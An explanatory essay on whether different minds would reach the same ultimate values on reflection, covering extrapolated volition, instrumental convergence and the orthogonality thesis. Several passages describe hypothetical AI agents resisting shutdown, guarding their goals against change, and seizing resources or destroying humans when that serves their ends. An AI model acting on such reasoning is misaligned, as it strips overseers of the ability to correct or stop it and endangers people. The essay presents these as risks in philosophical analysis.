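# Would Different Minds Reach the Same Ultimate Values on Reflection?

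## What would it mean for values to converge?

The convergence thesis is the claim that many different minds, including some that are not human, would end up valuing about the same things for their own sake if they learned the facts, corrected their mistakes and kept thinking until more thought made no difference. If the thesis is true, a civilisation's ultimate values are no more an accident of its history than the theorems it proves. If it is false, those values depend on the civilisation's biology, its culture or how its debates happened to go, and another civilisation that reflected just as well could end up with different ones.

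The question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, which studies what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. It also matters in practice, because someone who expects convergence has less reason to worry about whose values guide the distant future, as long as whoever holds power reflects carefully. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research group Forethought, describes an extreme version of this view, in which even a global dictator might work out what is good, come to want it and mostly bring it about. Forethought argues against relying on this, but a surprising number of people who commented on its drafts believed it.

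### Ends and means

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something the agent values only as a means to something else. Philosophers make a closely related distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake".

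Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who wants chocolate pockets their car keys so they can drive to the supermarket for some. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. They no longer have a reason to pocket the keys, though they like chocolate as much as before.

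The convergence thesis is only about terminal values. Agents who disagree completely about ends may still seek the same means, such as resources and survival. This tendency, called instrumental convergence, could hold even if no two species ever came to agree on ends.

### From present wants to extrapolated values

An agent's current wants rest partly on mistakes, so they are a poor guide to what it would value on reflection. Value extrapolation means working out what the agent would value if it knew more, reasoned better and reflected longer. The values it would then hold are its extrapolated values.

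*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the simplest case. Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Once Fred learns this, he stops wanting box A but still wants the diamond.

Only an instrumental want changed in that example. Reflection can also change deeper attitudes, as it seems to have done for John Newton (1725–1807), a captain of English slave ships who became an abolitionist. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* examines Newton's 1788 essay against the slave trade. Newton used his long acquaintance with West Africa to rebut stories that people told to excuse slavery, such as that African parents commonly sold their children, and he described the voyage as the captives must have experienced it. His conversion to Christianity may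 explain part of the change. But Ben-Moshe points out that even a slaveholder accepts a standard of impartiality when he settles disputes among fellow slaveholders. On that reading, Newton lost his indifference to the captives but kept the standard and applied it to more people.

Philosophers have specified the extrapolation process in several ways, some of which come much closer than others to assuming convergence from the start.

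Ideal observer theories tie moral judgements to the reactions of an imagined judge. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, and Firth thought that a plausible description of such a being would be "a partial description of God". Because this requires every ideal observer to react the same way, an act would be neither wrong nor right if two of them reacted to it differently. Thomas Carson concluded that ideal observers might all agree on some questions but not on others, in which case only some moral questions have objectively correct answers.

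Adam Smith's impartial spectator, two centuries older, is a more modest figure, a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter. People imagine this spectator by drawing on their experience of judging others and being judged. In the first stage of Ben-Moshe's account, the spectator forms within one society and may keep that society's prejudices. In the second stage, a universal spectator, who could be anybody, can judge the society itself. The universal spectator rules out slavery and genocide but leaves plenty to local custom. Smith remarked that manners admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court.

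Reflective equilibrium, the method that John Rawls proposed for moral philosophy, starts from a person's own considered judgements rather than those of an imagined judge. Considered judgements are those the person makes when adequately informed, calm and with nothing to gain. The person looks for general principles that would explain these judgements and, where the two clash, revises either side until they fit. The narrow form allows only small repairs to the initial judgements. In the wide form, the person weighs every plausible rival principle, with the arguments for it and the relevant science, and may end up with a completely different outlook. Rawls later called an equilibrium "general" when everyone affirms the same conception, but the method doesn't guarantee one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* records his admission that even a single person may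 have no unique equilibrium, and that the initial judgements or the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles that person reaches.

Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. It would act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together", wherever those wishes agree. He names three sources of trouble, which he calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread means that the extrapolation might come out several ways. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with a man who would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Agreement depends on how strong and clear wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity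 might block a weak and muddled preference of 60%. It takes less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer towards a specific one.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, limits it to what most people would predictably want in common after extrapolation. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about other things. So the proposal does not assume that humans converge. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand unifying theory of what to care about, and he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

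### The thesis stated exactly

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt states the thesis as the claim that a non-tiny share of possible minds would reach roughly the same values on reflection, and that these values would match what we would end up thinking good. He puts the probability at about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, and says the number is not robust.

The wording allows exceptions, so a mind that still wanted paperclips however long it reflected would not refute the thesis. The agreeing group has to include humans, because a million alien species might agree on something that no human would ever accept. "Approximately" is harder to interpret, because if value is fragile, so that losing one ingredient spoils the rest, a near match might be worth very little.

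Another difficulty is that there are infinitely many possible minds, so a share of them has no definite size until someone decides how to weight them. Weighting minds by how often evolution produces them could give a very different answer from counting every mind a computer could run. Cotton-Barratt does not choose between weightings.

His 75% also covers two routes to agreement. Reflection might lead minds directly to the same values, or minds with different values might bargain their way to a common aim, perhaps through acausal cooperation, in which agents who cannot communicate reason about each other's decisions.

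Let E(m, v, r, o) be the values that a mind of kind m ends up with if it starts with values v, reflects by procedure r, and encounters the arguments in order o. Convergence means that E stays roughly the same when all four inputs vary widely.

Humans' present agreement in starting values is weak evidence about v, because humans have done little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in heading will have put them far apart.

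The procedure r must meet some standard to count as extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's example, replacing Fred with a potted plant and decoding the waving of its leaves would not count. The standard cannot be "whatever leads to the right values", because that would make the thesis true by definition. Ben-Moshe notes the same danger of circularity for ideal observers. Yudkowsky left open whether all the procedures that meet a fair standard would lead to essentially one end point or to several, each stable when judged by its own values.

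Reflection is path-dependent if the order in which people encounter arguments affects their conclusions. The essay *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* distinguishes two possibilities. One series of arguments might convince everyone and lead them to the same values. Other series, which the same people would accept just as readily, might drive them apart. If both are true, agreement would depend on which series people were given.

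Smith's spectator depends on sympathy, so a mind without sympathy could know every fact and never go through the process Smith describes. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal value, is a general reason to expect the kind of mind, m, to matter.

### How wide, and how complete?

Claims that values converge differ in how much they allow to vary. For a single person, only the procedure and order of reflection vary. If the claim holds for Fred, he would reach the same values whether he read Kant or Bentham first. A claim about all humans also allows starting values to vary, within the human range. A claim about evolved social species adds other kinds of mind, but only ones that evolution shaped for life in groups. The widest claim covers most possible minds, including artificial ones with no evolutionary past.

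Evidence for a narrow claim of convergence gives limited support to a wider one, since humans might agree because of something peculiar to humans. If the narrow claim fails, that is stronger evidence against the wider one. For example, if Fred's extrapolated values depend on what he read first, he has no single set of them for an alien to share.

Agreement can also be complete or partial. The strong claim is that all agents would have the same extrapolated values. The weak claim is that there is at least one thing they would all endorse. Adding another agent can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it, and the overlap might contain only a few prohibitions. Coherent extrapolated volition can work with just this overlap. Cotton-Barratt's thesis requires something close to complete agreement, though only among a sizeable share of minds.

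Values that met his condition would be generic, meaning that a brief description could pick them out. Cotton-Barratt suggests that "evolved social intelligence" together with the skill of moral reflection might be enough. He means brief in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A few lines of code determine all the digits of pi, for example, although computing the trillionth takes a great deal of work. Similarly, a short description might determine the values even if applying them to a real decision took vast computation.

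Yudkowsky, by contrast, imagines human psychology as a utility function with hundreds of components, one for each human drive. A programmer gives a machine ten good principles, which capture only ten of those components, and the machine disregards the rest. If human values are like that, and reflection does not simplify them, no short description will specify them.

### Six positions between full convergence and none

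The computer engineer Wei Dai set out six views in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* and was undecided among them. They run roughly from the most convergence to the least, with his academic labels in brackets. "Internalist" here means that recognising a moral fact is enough to motivate whoever recognises it.

1. There are facts about what preferences one should have, and species that build great civilisations tend to discover them, as they discover the right way to make decisions. Most intelligent beings therefore share similar preferences. Paperclip maximisers arise now and then but remain a minor presence. (Realist and internalist.)
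2. Such facts exist, and most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can find them and respond to them, but that part is not in full control. Most beings end with shared moral values alongside idiosyncratic ones. (Realist and externalist.)
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value. There are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences. (Relativist.)
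4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection settles down, and each can reasonably call the result their real values. (Subjectivist.)
5. Reflection does not settle down even for one person. The outcome might depend on a cup of coffee beforehand, or on which philosophical argument came first. (Moral anti-realist.)
6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational. No decision theory, for example, does best in every situation. (Normative anti-realist.)

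Universal preferences correspond to the strong claim, a single X. The mixture of shared and idiosyncratic values corresponds to the overlap Y. Correct rules for turning drives into preferences would give each starting point a correct endpoint, but those endpoints could differ. Wei Dai deliberately excluded bargains from the scheme, so a species that merged its preferences with others' through a deal would not count as an example of universal preferences. His universal-preferences position is therefore narrower than the thesis to which Cotton-Barratt gives 75%.

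Yudkowsky replied to the post and, accepting its terminology for the sake of argument, placed himself at "3-4", between the view that there are correct rules for forming preferences and the view that each person's values settle on reflection. He rejected the idea of a fact that would motivate every possible mind that knew it. He argued that people who believe in such a fact mistake the way certain facts move us for a property of the facts themselves. He added that the laws of physics contain no "<" or ">" signs to rank one outcome above another. His position is compatible with much agreement among humans, whose drives are alike to begin with, but it gives no reason to expect the same of aliens.

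### Convergence and moral realism

Wei Dai derives universal preferences from facts about what one should prefer, but one commenter noticed that intelligent beings might come to share preferences for some other reason, such as similar evolution. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and moral anti-realism is the view that none are. The convergence thesis is a prediction about what minds would do, so it could be true even if moral realism is false.

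*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* illustrates the point with pairs of philosophers. A Kantian who rejects realism and a realist who takes moral facts to be part of the natural world could agree that all humans would reach the same ideals after the right sort of reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals were true in some further sense. A follower of Hume who rejects realism and a realist who places moral facts outside nature could agree that human values are too varied ever to converge, though the realist would still hold that one set is correct.

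One can coherently accept moral realism and reject convergence, because minds may be unable to detect the moral facts, or may detect them and not care. Defenders of reflective equilibrium similarly argue that people could reach different equilibria even if the moral facts are fixed. Cotton-Barratt calls the convergence thesis something like an empirical analogue of realism, and thinks realism suggests convergence but does not imply it. Some writers, however, define realism to include agreement under ideal reflection, so the two claims are not independent under their definition.

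For a realist, then, convergence alone is not enough, because minds could widely agree on a mistake. Forethought asks for convergence that is "widespread, accurate, and motivational", meaning that most people with power reach the correct view and want to act on it. An anti-realist has less reason to worry about agreement, having no independent standard by which the end point of everyone's best reflection could be mistaken. But an anti-realist also has to explain what would produce agreement if there is no moral truth to find.

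## How does agreement on ends differ from agreement on means?

Instrumental convergence can produce agreement even if there are no moral truths. This agreement is easy to mistake for evidence that values converge, because agents who will never agree on ends can still agree on means for a very long time.

### Why agents with different ends want the same means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro explains the idea with a robot that values only playing good chess. Even without a built-in fear of death, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off if it can foresee the effects of its actions, because it can't play chess while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily.

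The same reasoning applies to more than survival. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, Omohundro points out that space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and that the robot has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. The robot also has reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would improve every game it plays afterward. It has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences too. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip without ending up better off by their own standards.

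An agent also has reason to protect its ends. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who could give it the goal of burning them. If the arsonist succeeded, the agent would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now cares about. By its present values, that is about the worst outcome possible, so it will try to keep those values.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner tug, like hunger. People file their tax returns because not filing would cause trouble that got in the way of most other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

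Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same instrumental values, because these would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning and knowledge, better technology, and resources.

"A wide range" does not mean all, and each kind has exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to avoid losing one copy if the others share its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Knowledge takes resources, and an agent with no use for it may do better without it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims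 until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology is a means only for those whose ends it serves, so handloom weavers could have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms.

Even an agent with a limited goal could have a reason to seek more resources. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. It would have no reason to stop as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about.

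### Why this is not evidence for convergence

According to the argument for instrumental convergence, agents with different ends would still behave alike. So we should expect similar behaviour whether or not different minds would reach the same ultimate values on reflection. If astronomers found a hundred alien civilisations that all built power stations and observatories, they would learn very little about whether those civilisations would ever agree on what the power and knowledge were for.

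Protecting one's ends, one of the shared means, even counts against the thesis. If agents do this, a society that values paperclips has a reason to stop reflecting when it foresees that further reflection would change its values, and different starting values would then stay different.

Goal preservation is a bigger obstacle to convergence among minds with explicit goals than among minds like ours. Bostrom notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those values are. Someone in that position can treat reflection as a way of finding out what they value, rather than as a threat to it. An agent that already has a complete and explicit list of its ends can't treat reflection this way.

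Cotton-Barratt gives an example of how shared means could look like shared morality. He imagines one society whose members deeply value paperclips and another whose members deeply value staples. Both might prohibit stealing, because a society without theft runs better and eventually makes more stationery. They might also develop similar ideas about how to allocate resources.

Suppose each society has also gathered 100 units of steel, and each unit can make either one paperclip or one staple. The values below ignore trade.

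| What exists | Worth to the paperclip society | Worth to the staple society |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units of unspent steel in its own warehouse | 100 | 100 |
| 100 paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| 100 staples | 0 | 100 |

A visitor who came before the factories opened would find two peoples with similar laws and full warehouses who both value steel highly, and might well conclude that they shared the same values. After the factories have run, each society has something that it values at 100 and the other values at nothing.

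Even about steel, the two societies agree less than they seem to, since each wants the steel in its own warehouse. If either controlled all 200 units, it would make 200 of its own product and none of the other's. The ban on theft could fail in the same way, because a society that forbids theft only to get more paperclips has no objection to robbing its neighbour when it can do so safely. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might treat humans well as long as that was the best way to get more digits, and destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

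### What happens when means are plentiful

This suggests testing any agreement about what is good by asking whether it would survive if the means were plentiful and the parties only had to decide what to use them for. The two societies fail this test because they agree on gathering steel but not on what to use it for.

"Plentiful" has to be defined carefully, because a society that always wants more paperclips will never think it has enough steel. It helps to imagine that each party has a fixed stock of resources and no further need to save, trade or defend itself, and to ask what it would do with them.

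People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought argues that this is weak evidence that they would agree in the end, because all three are useful for so many purposes. For example, hedonists think that how well a person's life goes depends only on how pleasant their experiences are, while preference-satisfaction theorists think it depends on whether they get what they want. Both would favour curing someone's malaria, because the cure relieves suffering and lets the person do what they want, but neither group thinks health is good in itself.

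Forethought imagines hedonists and preference-satisfaction theorists each listing improvements in order of priority. Treating easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty come near the top of both lists, and the lists might match for a long way down, perhaps far beyond anything the world has yet achieved. But as technology improves, the easy gains run out and people can aim at much more specific kinds of life. The best life by hedonist standards might come to resemble unvarying bliss, in which the person has hardly any preferences left. A preference-satisfaction theorist could think each further step in that direction makes the life worse. Eventually, the next step towards one side's best future could rule out the other's.

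This does not show that humans disagree about ends. Many people value health or autonomy for its own sake as well as for its uses, and their agreement could survive abundance. Disagreement about means can also hide agreement about ends. For instance, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. So people's current statements about policies, or about goods as useful as health, are poor evidence of whether they agree about ends.

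Pressure to conform creates another difficulty. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others, so some agreement exists because agreeing is useful. Forethought's example is polygamy among the Mormons. Their church had endorsed it as a religious practice, but the US government pressed hard to end it, and in 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that plural marriage should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If their disapproval is sincere, it might well pass the abundance test today, even though the agreement began as a way to avoid trouble. But the view they came to share depended on who had the power to apply pressure, and a government that favoured polygamy could have produced the opposite view in the same way.

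### Would shared means be enough?

Someone might argue that agreement on ends is unnecessary if some of the things everyone needs are also good in themselves. Forethought suggests several candidates, including knowledge, feats of engineering and the spread of life. Almost any ambitious civilisation would produce some of each, so people could reach a good result without aiming at it.

People who value something only as a means may produce much less of it than people who value it as an end. Forethought gives the example of two book owners. Alice wants to own as many books as possible for the sake of owning them, while Bob buys books because he finds it useful to be well read. Alice will probably end up with far more, including many that she never reads. Bob has a reason to stop buying once he has a better use for the money, and if owning books is good in itself, he doesn't take that into account.

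A civilisation that wants knowledge only as a means is in Bob's position. It will pursue the physics that helps it build things but may neglect the rest. The shortfall is larger if the best things are not useful, which might be true of some kinds of experience, and even larger if some useful things are bad. Forethought concludes that the overlap between useful things and good things could make the future very good in absolute terms, but would probably not bring it close to the best achievable.

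### Making ends of the universal means

In 2008 a blogger who wrote as Roko noticed that a very large majority of agents would pursue certain things, such as creativity, as means. He called these "universal instrumental values" and suggested that we ought to value them for their own sake, so that agreement on means would become agreement on ends. Richard Hollerith had been developing a similar idea, which he called goal system zero. An agent following it would make itself more secure and robust, probably by sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and would improve its model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. Both men hoped to find values that did not depend on the accidents of human nature.

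Yudkowsky's first objection was that no action is strictly universal, since for any button one can describe a possible mind whose only goal is not to press it. He accepted that most minds might press some buttons, such as one that gave them free energy, but said this claim requires first deciding how much weight to give each kind of mind.

Yudkowsky also objected that Roko's proposal would keep the means and discard the reason for having them. Driving is useful for buying chocolate, getting to dinner parties and much else, and nearly every intelligent agent needs to travel. Roko's rule would therefore make travel an end, and we should drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had thought of creativity rather than driving because creativity already appealed to him as a human being. A commenter added that destroying all agents with different goals would also be useful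 to almost anyone. Another replied that animals seldom try this against their own species because the disadvantages are so great. That is fair as a prediction, but it makes the case against killing depend on those disadvantages.

Yudkowsky's deepest objection was to the claim that Roko's proposal is objective. Once the weights are fixed, the question "How many agents seek X as a means?" has the same answer whoever asks it, but so does "How much health is there in this region?" if "health" is precisely defined. Roko's proposal needs a further step, from "most agents seek X" to "I should value X for its own sake". Only someone who already cares about universality will take that step, so a paperclip maximiser would not. Yudkowsky compared Roko to the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species that cares about whether heaps of pebbles are prime. To a Pebblesorter, the fact that 91 is 7 times 13 is a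 powerful reason not to build a heap of 91. The arithmetic is objective, but it motivates only minds that care about primes. Roko likewise didn't notice his own standard for judging values, because he was always using it to judge them.

Roko conceded that most of this was right, and that finding universality attractive is itself a preference one could reject. He still thought it might be possible to pick out some system of values as special on objective grounds, though he doubted many people would care.

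The proposal is also ambiguous, as an exchange on Roko's blog showed. A commenter, Carl, pointed out that an agent that wants to maximise pleasure and one that wants to maximise suffering would each want power for agents like itself and not for the other. Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. But then nearly all of them seek "power for me", and agents who made that an end would describe it in the same words but still conflict with each other. If the end is instead power for agents in general, most agents don't seek it even as a means.

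The proposal supports the convergence thesis only if it gives minds with other ends a reason to adopt the new ones, but instrumental reasoning seems to give them a reason to refuse. A paperclip society that came to value steel for its own sake would stockpile the steel instead of making paperclips from it. If it foresaw this, it would protect its old values, as Omohundro's book-lover would.

### When means become ends anyway

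Means can also become ends without anyone adopting a theory about them, and sometimes the agent has good reason to allow this. Bostrom describes an agent that misses out on deals because its partners can't trust it to keep its side. If it can alter its own goals and let others inspect them, it may gain by making promise-keeping one of its final goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* describes criminal systems that, to avoid prison, accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions, which rank outcomes for them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and then reveals this desire to deter attackers.

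Here the change serves the agent's original ends, so goal preservation does not block it. The paperclip and staple societies could both come to value promise-keeping for its own sake, and that agreement would pass the abundance test. But each would adopt the new value only because it expected to get more of its own product by doing so, and it would have every reason to keep its old value too. The two societies would therefore probably share a few ends and otherwise still differ. To show that they would reach approximately the same values, one would have to show that the adopted ends came to outweigh the original ones. The revenge case also shows that an end can be useful to adopt without being attractive.

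A means can also become an end less deliberately, through habit. A man saves for his old age, becomes attached to the growing balance and eventually cannot bear to spend it. Yudkowsky suggests in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that the human mind keeps track of means and ends with a "rather ad-hoc system", which would help to explain how people come to treat a means as an end. A mind with a tidier system might never do so. And if the miser remembered why he had started saving, he might go back to treating money as a means. Since the convergence thesis concerns what agents value after reflection, anyone defending it by appeal to habit has to show that many kinds of mind acquire ends in this way and would keep them after noticing how they got them.

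Natural selection probably did something similar on a larger scale. Enjoying food, loving their children and seeking status helped our ancestors leave descendants. People now value these things for themselves, and few care about maximising their number of descendants. The blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes an opponent of the orthogonality thesis who goes much further, claiming that nature has only ever produced terminal values by "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", and that Omohundro's drives are therefore the only real purposes.

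The historical claim may be roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A parent who loves a child does not love the child as a contribution to survival, whatever the origin of the feeling. Selection also acts on what creatures do, and different ends can lead to the same behaviour. Parents might look after their young from love, from pride or from a sense of duty, and the young would survive in each case. The differences would matter later, when the parents had time and resources to spare. So even if every evolving species needed the same means, each could turn them into different ends. The argument would have to show that selection favours particular ends as well as the behaviour they produce. (Whether selection for cooperation does this is a separate question.)

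Permanent competition might favour accumulation as an end. If the paperclip society spends its steel while a rival invests everything in getting more, the rival will outgrow it. After enough rounds, the survivors might all be agents that accumulate and never spend. They would share an end because the others had lost, not because reflection had persuaded anyone. Milder competition would allow more variety. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future may save more and so come to control more wealth, but patient people can be saving for almost anything, including something worthless.

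Cotton-Barratt thinks that much of human morality developed to serve human reproduction, and that people who reflect have already moved beyond that purpose. He compares the purpose to scaffolding that we will eventually take down. If he is right, we have our values because they were useful to our ancestors, but that doesn't determine which ones we would keep. For that history to support convergence, species with different evolutionary starting points would have to end up keeping roughly the same values.

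## If a mind can have any goal, can values still converge?

The best-known objection to the convergence thesis appeals to the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal value. If so, the objection goes, no amount of thinking could lead everyone to the same values. Bostrom, who named the thesis, pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible mind at more or less every point. One such mind might be far cleverer than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. But people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims, and not all of them conflict with convergence.

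### Possible, easy to build or typical

The most modest claim is that such minds are possible, with a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't store a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also excludes goals that nobody could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

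The convergence thesis allows exceptions, so a brilliant sand-counter could exist even if the thesis is true. Only the stronger claim that *every* possible mind would reach the same values rules out such a mind.

Arbital's strong form adds that minds with strange goals are no harder to build than others, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way, without needing a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are.

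In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) interprets the strong form of the orthogonality thesis to mean that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. Suppose we also weight minds by simplicity, so that each extra bit of code halves a mind's weight. If one goal takes 20 more bits to write down than another, minds with the longer goal will be about a million times rarer, and that ratio will be the same at every level of intelligence. Many minds could still agree if their shared values had a short description, as Cotton-Barratt suspects ours might, but thinking harder would not be the cause of their agreement.

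The most ambitious claim is that intelligence and values are independent among the minds that evolution, engineering and other real processes tend to produce. You can then learn almost nothing about what a mind wants from how intelligent it is. If this also holds for minds that have reflected for a long time, it contradicts the idea that reflection brings values together.

Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, worries that people move from the claim that any level of intelligence can possibly be combined with any goal to the claim that the two are unrelated. In a small poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals, though some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options that described mere possibility.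 Cooper argues that the two main papers on the subject, by Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong, support only the first claim. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly acknowledge in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the thesis leaves open how easy it is to give an AI one goal rather than another.

### The arguments for orthogonality

Bostrom argues that a mind could be very intelligent without having good goals. One objection is that such a mind would discover what is good, and that believing it would make the mind act on it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's case doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, or a mind could be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. Someone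 might also build a powerful planning system so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at planning. This narrow definition makes orthogonality easier to defend but less relevant to convergence, since a mind can plan superbly without ever reflecting on its ends.

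Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, a 2012 draft of a paper published in 2013, argues that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal. He excludes goals too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

1. **Such agents can exist in theory.** AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and Armstrong treats its goal as something one can simply plug in. He then imagines an agent like AIXI designing a smaller one that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. Anyone who thinks the smaller agent is impossible must think that this designer would fail, and so would a society that spent a million years trying. (A commenter objected that AIXI as defined can maximise only a reward signal, not any state of the world. Armstrong thanked him and said he would see what he could rescue.)
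2. **People could build them at human level, if they can build human-level AI at all.** Human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI modelled on a person could share that person's goals. Designers could go further by building in a subsystem that threatens the rest of the mind unless it pursues some goal. A gunman can likewise make someone do almost anything without changing how clever they are.
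3. **The same holds for superintelligence.** Suppose instead that every superintelligence we designed would end up with one of a few goals. Then a designer who wanted some other goal, knew about the danger and used every available trick to prevent it would still fail. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. He also asks why, if designers keep missing their targets, their mistakes should produce fewer kinds of goals rather than more.

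This is a good argument against the view that convergence is inevitable. But showing that convergence can be prevented doesn't show that it is rare when nobody prevents it. Balls tend to roll downhill, even though you can stop one by nailing it in place. Some of Armstrong's tricks, such as programming an AI not to care about morality, are rather like the nail, because they produce minds that don't reflect on their ends in the relevant way.

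Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) argues that a claim about all the minds a trillion bits could specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. If one mind registers agreement with an argument by setting a transistor to +3 volts, someone could build a nearly identical mind that sets it to −3 volts instead. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends on the mind that hears it. Yudkowsky adds that removing every assumption from a mind would leave something that can't reason at all, like a rock, rather than a perfectly impartial reasoner.

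However, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that the same reasoning applies to mathematics and science. Some possible mind rejects 2 + 2 = 4, yet hardly anyone concludes that arithmetic is a matter of taste. So the existence of dissenters doesn't refute moral realism or convergence. Arbital grants that someone could accept that minds with bizarre goals exist and still expect them to be weak or rare. Its better argument is that the two cases differ, because a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will keep miscounting and so fail at whatever it is trying to do. Preferring paperclips to people need not cause any such mistakes, so a mind with that preference gets no similar signal that something is wrong.

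*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008), a parable by Yudkowsky, describes the Pebblesorters, a species that cares about heaps with a prime number of pebbles but can't say what makes a heap correct. A leader called Biko declared 91 correct, and it took centuries for educated opinion to turn against him. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957. Because richer and better-educated societies have agreed on ever larger heaps, most Pebblesorters assume that a superintelligent machine would build correct heaps too. The machine probably would recognize correct heaps, but it would have no reason to care about them.

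Humans, like the Pebblesorters, might come to agree completely about morality and still have found only what matters to their own species. But the parable can't show that this is our situation, because Yudkowsky chose a value that other minds would obviously not share. Kindness might be more widespread. In *Orthogonality*, a bird whose species wants a prime number of stones in each nest doubts that aliens would have a sense of humour, but she can imagine love and friendship arising in "quite a few evolved species".

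### Why a settled goal resists reflection

Agents with definite goals have a reason to protect them, and *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains how this works when an agent reflects on its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips, so it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it. By that standard, the best goal is nearly always the one it already has.

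The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", and would have included some measure of worthiness.

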